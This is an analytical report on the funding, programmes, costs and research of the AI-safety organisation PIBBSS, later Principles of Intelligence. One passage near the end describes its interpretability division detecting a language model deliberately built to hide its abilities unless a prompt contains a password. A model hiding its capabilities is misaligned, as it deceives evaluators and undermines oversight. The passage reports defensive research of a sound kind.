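The LTFF's paragraph on its first grant included a reason for the grant and Evan Hubinger's doubt about retention, which PIBBSS could have answered by reporting where its fellows went. In the same report, Bergal and colleagues wrote that explaining decisions publicly was valuable to others, even though they were shortening most of their own explanations. When SFF's recommendation fell from $186,000 to $49,000, PIBBSS had no published criticism to answer. Unlike the LTFF, SFF did publish a breakdown of how support was divided among groups of evaluators.

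## Larger grants, wider programmes and a new name

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the alignment training programme MATS (formerly SERI MATS), granted PIBBSS $25,000 when it was asking donors for about $3 million to support researchers all year round. The grant came with the fullest published case for and against funding PIBBSS.

### Affiliates and residents

PIBBSS first offered longer support in autumn 2023, when it advertised for its first research affiliates. It would pay them $5,000 a month for six months, and possibly for 12, to pursue research of their choice. They would have a call with a staff member about every two weeks, and attend a retreat and write a report each quarter. PIBBSS expected to hire two to six people. It treated the programme as an experiment, though it hoped eventually to offer permanent positions.

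Affiliateships partly addressed Evan Hubinger's doubt about whether fellows would stay in the field. A fellow who wanted to leave neuroscience, for example, could now apply for one when the summer ended.

A lack of money limited the size of the first group of affiliates. While choosing them, PIBBSS told donors that it would have liked to make at least two more offers, and that each additional affiliate would cost $35,000 for six months, including $30,000 in salary. Pay has since risen to between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, according to *Affiliate Program* by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt).

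The third programme was a six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists. PIBBSS set it up with Iliad, an organisation that works on mathematical approaches to alignment. The listing for *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* gave a deadline of 2 November 2025 and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. That is $1,000 to $2,500 a week, compared with roughly $700 to $900 for a summer fellow.

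| Programme | Length | Pay | Estimated cost of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 3 months | $3,000–4,000 a month | $20,000–30,000 |
| Affiliates, first group | 6 months | $5,000 a month | $35,000 |
| Affiliates, later estimate | 6 months | Not stated | $50,000 |
| Residency | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000 in total | Not published |

By the later estimate, an affiliate costs about $8,300 a month and a fellow costs up to $10,000, even though the affiliate earns more. Fellows' costs include retreats and often housing, spread over only three months.

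The organisers wrote in their call for residents, reproduced in the blog post *Research Residency 2026*, that they wanted residents to go on to win philanthropic funding to start new research groups or support other research projects. A funder that paid for the residency could therefore expect more applications later. After one pilot, Iliad replaced the residency with a month-long taught course and a three-month fellowship in collaboration with Principles of Intelligence, according to its 2026 post *Announcing*. Iliad wanted fellows to have enough time to produce substantial research, which suggests that the six-week residency had been too short.

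### The Manifund appeal

In 2024 PIBBSS appealed for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects publicly. It set out three budgets:

| | Bare bones | Main request | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.2 million | $3 million | $5.1 million |
| Period | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Full-time technical staff, on average | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fellows | 10 | 20 | 20 in each of two years |
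| Cost per month | $100,000 | $167,000 | $213,000 |

PIBBSS did not break these totals down, but it published some unit costs. A month of basic operations cost about $20,000 and an extra fellow cost $30,000. If technical staff cost the same as affiliates, these figures account for $940,000 of the smallest budget and about $2 million of the main one. The remaining $1 million in the main request would have to cover workshops, retreats, reading groups, someone to lead the fellowship, and any staff who earned more than an affiliate. That seems plausible, but a donor would have had to ask PIBBSS for a breakdown to check.

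Donors could choose to fund a single programme. PIBBSS wrote in January 2025 that it would spend unrestricted donations on more fellows before adding affiliates or other technical staff.

PIBBSS told prospective donors on the EA Forum that its money would run out in about six months. With so little funding, it couldn't safely promise anyone a year's salary. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on the admissions team, later wrote under the Manifund appeal that, as far as he knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year's money in hand, even though its strategy depended on a few long-term bets succeeding. He also mentioned SFF's matching pledge.

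### Kidd's case for PIBBSS

Kidd thought that PIBBSS mainly supported basic research, some of which had a low chance of succeeding. Such research could become critical if more practical approaches failed, such as building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research itself. It could also become critical if there were a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly spread to new areas but its alignment does not. Kidd considered these scenarios less likely than PIBBSS did, and he preferred the mix of research at MATS, which was about half basic and half applied. But AI companies and MATS already supported plenty of applied work, so he thought another dollar might do more good at PIBBSS.

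He also argued that PIBBSS could develop the rare researchers whom MATS calls "Connectors", who link theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. The more common "Iterators" improve on existing lines. Few employers advertise for Connectors, and Kidd thought that training one would ideally take 12 to 24 months. MATS lasted only ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to suit its mentors' existing projects.

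This is a good argument for affiliateships but a weaker one for the summer fellowship, which is only slightly longer than MATS. PIBBSS gave fellows priority for new money a few months later. Fellows cost less than affiliates, and some may become affiliates, but three months is far short of Kidd's ideal.

His third argument was that large funders had moved towards applied research and the testing of AI models, and away from interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and agent foundations. But at least one large funder still supported ambitious interpretability after that. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its largest ever for AI safety, to an organisation formed when the research groups Timaeus and Resolution merged. Timaeus is known for developmental interpretability, which uses mathematical theory to study how structure forms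 in a model during training. PIBBSS had cited this research as proof that established academics could open new directions. The grant is not evidence about agent foundations, which may still be short of money.

### Three examples of PIBBSS's research

Kidd picked out three researchers to show that PIBBSS could help experienced people apply their skills to AI safety.

The best example is Adam Shai, who became a PIBBSS affiliate after a doctorate in neuroscience from Caltech and more than ten years of research experience. He works with computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Shai and his colleagues trained small language models on sequences whose hidden structure they knew. The theory predicts a particular geometric pattern in a good predictor's beliefs about that structure, and they found the pattern in the models'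 internal activity. PIBBSS reported that the write-up of this work was the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Upvotes measure what forum readers found exciting, and the result does not by itself make any AI system safer. But Shai later founded a research organisation, Simplex, which Principles of Intelligence still named as a possible collaborator in 2026.

PIBBSS also plausibly contributed to this success. Its research manager, Lucas Teixeira, a former machine-learning engineer, helped with the experiments. PIBBSS believed his help had made them faster and better, and Shai called his time at PIBBSS probably his best research experience so far.

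Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed strict liability for AI developers, is better evidence that a fellow can stay in the field. He has since become a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He credits the 2023 fellowship with giving him his start in AI safety, though he also joined PIBBSS's board, so he is not a neutral source. Vox covered his paper, but that is far from a change in the law. His work is also a concrete policy proposal, so it does little to support Kidd's argument that PIBBSS fills a gap in basic technical research.

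The evidence on Martín Soto is the thinnest. He worked on "logical updatelessness", a topic in decision theory. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before receiving new information, and the logical version extends this to mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, put the chance that Soto would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment" at 20%. This is high praise from someone who knows the subject, but it concerns Soto's promise, and PIBBSS's list of notable research included no paper of his.

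Three people out of about 50 fellows can justify a programme that aims for rare successes if at least one success is large enough, and Shai's might be. But Kidd chose from the examples PIBBSS had put forward, so his choice is weak evidence about the typical fellow.

PIBBSS's list helps answer an earlier complaint that the first summer had produced too little published research. In 2024, a 2022 project on how learning systems could motivate themselves appeared at a cognitive science conference, and a 2023 project on how machines could learn social norms appeared at a conference on multi-agent systems. The organisers' explanation that papers take time was at least partly right.

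### Kidd's doubts, and how they have held up

Kidd worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this might attract funders but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". No reply from PIBBSS appears under his comment, but in the appeal it had criticised the usual methods of interpretability. It wrote that researchers did too little to rule out chance explanations and relied on plausible-sounding labels for what they found inside a model.

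The drift continued, at least in subject matter. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, a mentor described one result of the 2024 fellowship as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is respectable, but such a paper in a busy field is hardly what Kidd wanted from PIBBSS. In July 2026 the organisation launched an internal research division for interpretability. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes three teams that use ideas from statistical physics. One develops theory, another builds tools for examining models, and the third creates artificial data with a known structure so that researchers can check whether a tool finds it.

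The division takes an unusual approach to a common subject. It hopes to describe a neural network much as physicists can describe a gas, without tracking every molecule. Some of the results are already quite practical. PIRAMID reported a method that searches for small changes to a model that have large effects on its behaviour. Researchers had deliberately built one language model to hide its abilities unless a prompt contained a password, and the method recovered 85% of the hidden performance with fewer than 64 prompts. It might do worse on a fault that arose by accident.

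Kidd was therefore right about the subject but only partly right that it would be mainstream. The fellowship remains broad, and its latest call invites ecologists, linguists and media scholars. The organisation's own research, where people can stay longest, covers a narrower range of disciplines.

Kidd's second doubt was about how PIBBSS chose applicants. He had not examined the process, but suspected from his experience at MATS that it could be better. He urged PIBBSS to publish its methods for selecting people and research, and to ask for comments. PIBBSS publishes the stages of selection, but has not said how it scores applicants or whether high scores predict good research. Applicants to the latest fellowship submitted a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, then had up to three rounds of interviews in which they developed a proposal and found a mentor. Affiliates might also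 do a work task of two to five hours. PIBBSS has disclosed more about its research priorities, since the new division publishes targets for the next 6 to 12 months that outsiders can later check.

Kidd also doubted that his $25,000 would change much. It was less than 1% of the main request and would not have paid for one more fellow at PIBBSS's higher estimate of the cost per fellow. He gave the minimum that the project needed on Manifund, so that other donors would have time to consider it, and said he might give more if PIBBSS failed to raise enough elsewhere.

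Neither Kidd nor Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, claimed to have assessed the research independently. Kidd wrote that he did not know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather defer to experts, and that PIBBSS was well placed to provide that expertise. Chen wrote that he was generally deferring to Kidd.

### Open Philanthropy returns

In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to PIBBSS totalling $1,686,290, about seven times its $239,000 grant of March 2023. The grant page of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the same purpose as before, a summer research fellowship for academics, and files the grants under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The page does not give the amount of each grant or a reason for the increase.

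The grants can hardly have funded only one summer's fellowship. At PIBBSS's higher estimate of $30,000 per fellow, the money would pay for 56 fellows, or nearly three cohorts of 20. Spent on a single cohort, it would come to $84,000 per fellow. The grants most likely covered more than one year, a share of the organisation's fixed costs, or both.

The total was also more than the bare-bones budget, and it was 56% of the main request. With the full SFF recommendation for 2025, PIBBSS would have had $2.7 million, or 90% of what it asked for. But the SFF pledge depended on outside donations, and the stated purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant was the fellowship. Neither funder guaranteed the longer support that Kidd thought Connectors needed.

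### From PIBBSS to Principles of Intelligence

PIBBSS began using its new name publicly between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. The residency with the November deadline still went by the old name. In a notice of programmes with deadlines from 14 January 2026, the organisation called itself "Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS)". The new name may have been its legal name earlier, since SFF's 2025 list already includes it.

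There appears to be no public explanation for the name change. The organisation may have dropped the old name because it referred to biological and social systems, which no longer fit well now that the organisation increasingly recruits physicists and mathematicians. The fellowship is still called the PIBBSS Fellowship.

PIBBSS changed its name at roughly the same time as it took on the legal form that let it receive SFF money without Epistea. Its leadership had changed earlier. In July 2024, Nora Ammann announced in *New Executive Team and Board* that she was leaving to work on AI safety at ARIA, a British government research agency. Lucas Teixeira took charge of research and Dušan Nešić of operations, while Ammann joined a new board with Weil and three others. The research focus also began to shift before the renaming. In summer 2024, PIBBSS hired three researchers to help set its technical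 direction, and one of them, Dmitry Vaintrob, now leads the new division's theory team.

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) has gained more funders. In February 2026, its home page listed Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its interpretability division credits Coefficient Giving, the LTFF and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the British government, so PrincInt no longer relies on philanthropy alone. PrincInt did not say how much any of these funders gave. The LTFF's support for the division may be its 2024 grant, which partly covered affiliates, or a later one.

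### Programmes and staff in late 2026

The organisation now plans two fellowships a year. The summer 2026 programme is in London, and the first PIBBSS winter fellowship is scheduled for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 researchers. Winter fellows receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight, while London fellows received $4,000 a month and help with housing. At the earlier estimates, two cohorts of 20 would cost between $800,000 and $1.2 million a year. The organisation has not named a funder for the second cohort.

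In the Cape Town call, PIBBSS wrote that more than 73 alumni had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. That is close to the total number of people who had completed a fellowship by the end of 2025. PIBBSS counted about 50 fellows in 2024, and another cohort of around 20 would bring the total to about 70. Either almost nobody left the field, which would be remarkable, or the count includes people who returned to ordinary university jobs, so the figure may not answer Hubinger's question about retention.

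Principles of Intelligence has not published a staff total. It described its interpretability division as a small team that was about to expand, and early in 2026 it was hiring a full-time operations worker at $80,000 to $100,000 a year. The affiliate programme was not actively enrolling in March 2026, although it no longer required previous experience in AI safety. The organisation has instead advertised two-year postdoctoral positions for researchers who need longer than a summer. These are with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, and pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The positions are long enough for the training Kidd had in mind, but they are only for people working on the mathematics of interpretability.
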